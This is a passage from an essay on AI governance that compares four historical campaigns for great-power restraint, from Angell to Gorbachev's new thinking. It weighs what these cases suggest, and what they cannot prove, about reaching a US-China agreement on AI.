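Gorbachev therefore did not wait until he was 87% sure that the United States would cooperate, the threshold in the earlier example based on Drexler's payoffs. He could risk being wrong because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack. A government could not count on this protection if it believed a rival's superintelligence could disarm it.

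Evangelista also argues that new ideas had trouble reaching the top of the centralised Soviet state, but once the leader accepted them, he could act on them quickly. In the United States, outside experts could get a hearing more easily, but then had to overcome opposition from many other groups. Advocates of abundance might expect the same difference between Beijing and Washington.

### The four campaigns compared

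| | Angell | Atoms for Peace | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | New thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders had to understand | Conquest costs more than it brings | Every country can share nuclear plenty | Missile defences can make war more likely | Neither side is secure unless both are |
| Who spread it | A journalist, a foundation and study clubs | The US government, then an international agency | Scientists from both sides | Soviet advisers and their foreign contacts |
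| Did both sides believe it? | Many British readers did, but few Germans had read it | Both believed in the plenty, but not in restraint | Many scientists did, but the views of Soviet leaders are uncertain | Gorbachev did first, and American leaders partly and later |
| Did an institution carry it? | Only a private foundation | Yes, but the IAEA had no control over the two arsenals | Yes, scientific academies and arms control bodies | Yes, research institutes and then the party leadership |
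| Where did material pressure point? | Towards arming | Towards arming | Towards limits, since the defences were costly and might not work | Towards limits, because of Soviet decline |
| What did governments do? | Went to war | Built reactors and many more bombs | Limited defences but added warheads | Cut forces and ended the Cold War |
| Main rival explanation | German ambition or blundering leaders caused the war | The offer was mainly propaganda | Soviet leaders gave up something they thought useless | Economic decline forced a retreat |

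Material pressure fits the outcomes best. The two campaigns that came before an agreement between rivals recommended something that at least one side already had practical reasons to do. Angell and Eisenhower did not have this advantage. By the mid-1950s both superpowers believed that nuclear power would bring abundance, and each knew that the other believed it. From 1957 there was also an international institution to deliver that abundance, but none of this slowed the production of warheads.

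Who heard an idea mattered more than how many people heard it. Angell's book sold two million copies without visibly changing policy, while a few dozen scientists may have helped bring about a treaty. This supports Drexler's preference for specialists over a mass audience, provided the specialists can reach leaders. The Soviet scientists who discussed missile defence with Americans held senior posts at home, and some of Gorbachev's advisers had spent years inside the party.

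The two sides do not seem to have needed complete agreement. Soviet leaders may have signed the 1972 treaty without accepting the American theory behind it, and Gorbachev made large concessions while American leaders still doubted him. Both steps were fairly safe because each side kept enough missiles to retaliate. Advocates of an AI agreement could look for early steps that would do a country little harm if its rival cheated.

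Neither of the more successful campaigns relied on a promise of great wealth. The scientists warned of danger, and Gorbachev wanted relief from a burden as well as from the threat of war.

### How much four cases can prove

Four cases are too few to establish any of this. A factor that is unrelated to the outcome but present in two of the four cases has a one in six chance of matching the two successes exactly. Anyone who checks three such factors has a 42% chance of finding at least one that matches. Material pressure could be such a coincidence.

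The cases are also famous, and anyone who fills in the table already knows how they ended. That makes it easy to find, in hindsight, that pressure favoured limits whenever leaders agreed to them. A reader of Rani's study raised a similar concern, that Pugwash was chosen because it succeeded and so is weak evidence of how such dialogues usually turn out. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much the best ones can achieve. A fairer test would include forgotten campaigns, most of which probably failed.

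The table also contains no case in which material pressure favoured restraint but nobody had spread the ideas beforehand, so we can't tell from it whether Gorbachev or the negotiators of 1972 needed the ideas.

Each case is also an imperfect comparison for the AI race. Angell warned that victory in war would bring no profit, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a great deal. But in his time, as now, economic dependence gave one power a weapon as well as a reason for peace. Britain planned to use its control of shipping and finance against Germany, and the United States is using its control of advanced chips against China.

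Atoms for Peace never delivered abundance on the scale it promised. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked in the 1990s at less than a fifth. If AI multiplied output many times over within a decade, leaders might respond differently. Governments also owned most nuclear technology in 1953, so they could decide whether to share it, whereas private companies own the leading AI models.

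The 1972 negotiators could limit large radars and missile launchers, which satellites could photograph and count. AI developers can copy a model or improve an algorithm without anyone outside noticing. Missile defences were also of doubtful use at the time, but governments and companies already find AI valuable, so they would give up more by slowing down.

The biggest difference from Gorbachev's case is economic. He led a declining power and expected it to do better by leaving the contest. American and Chinese leaders both expect AI to make their countries stronger, so they lack a comparable reason to stop.
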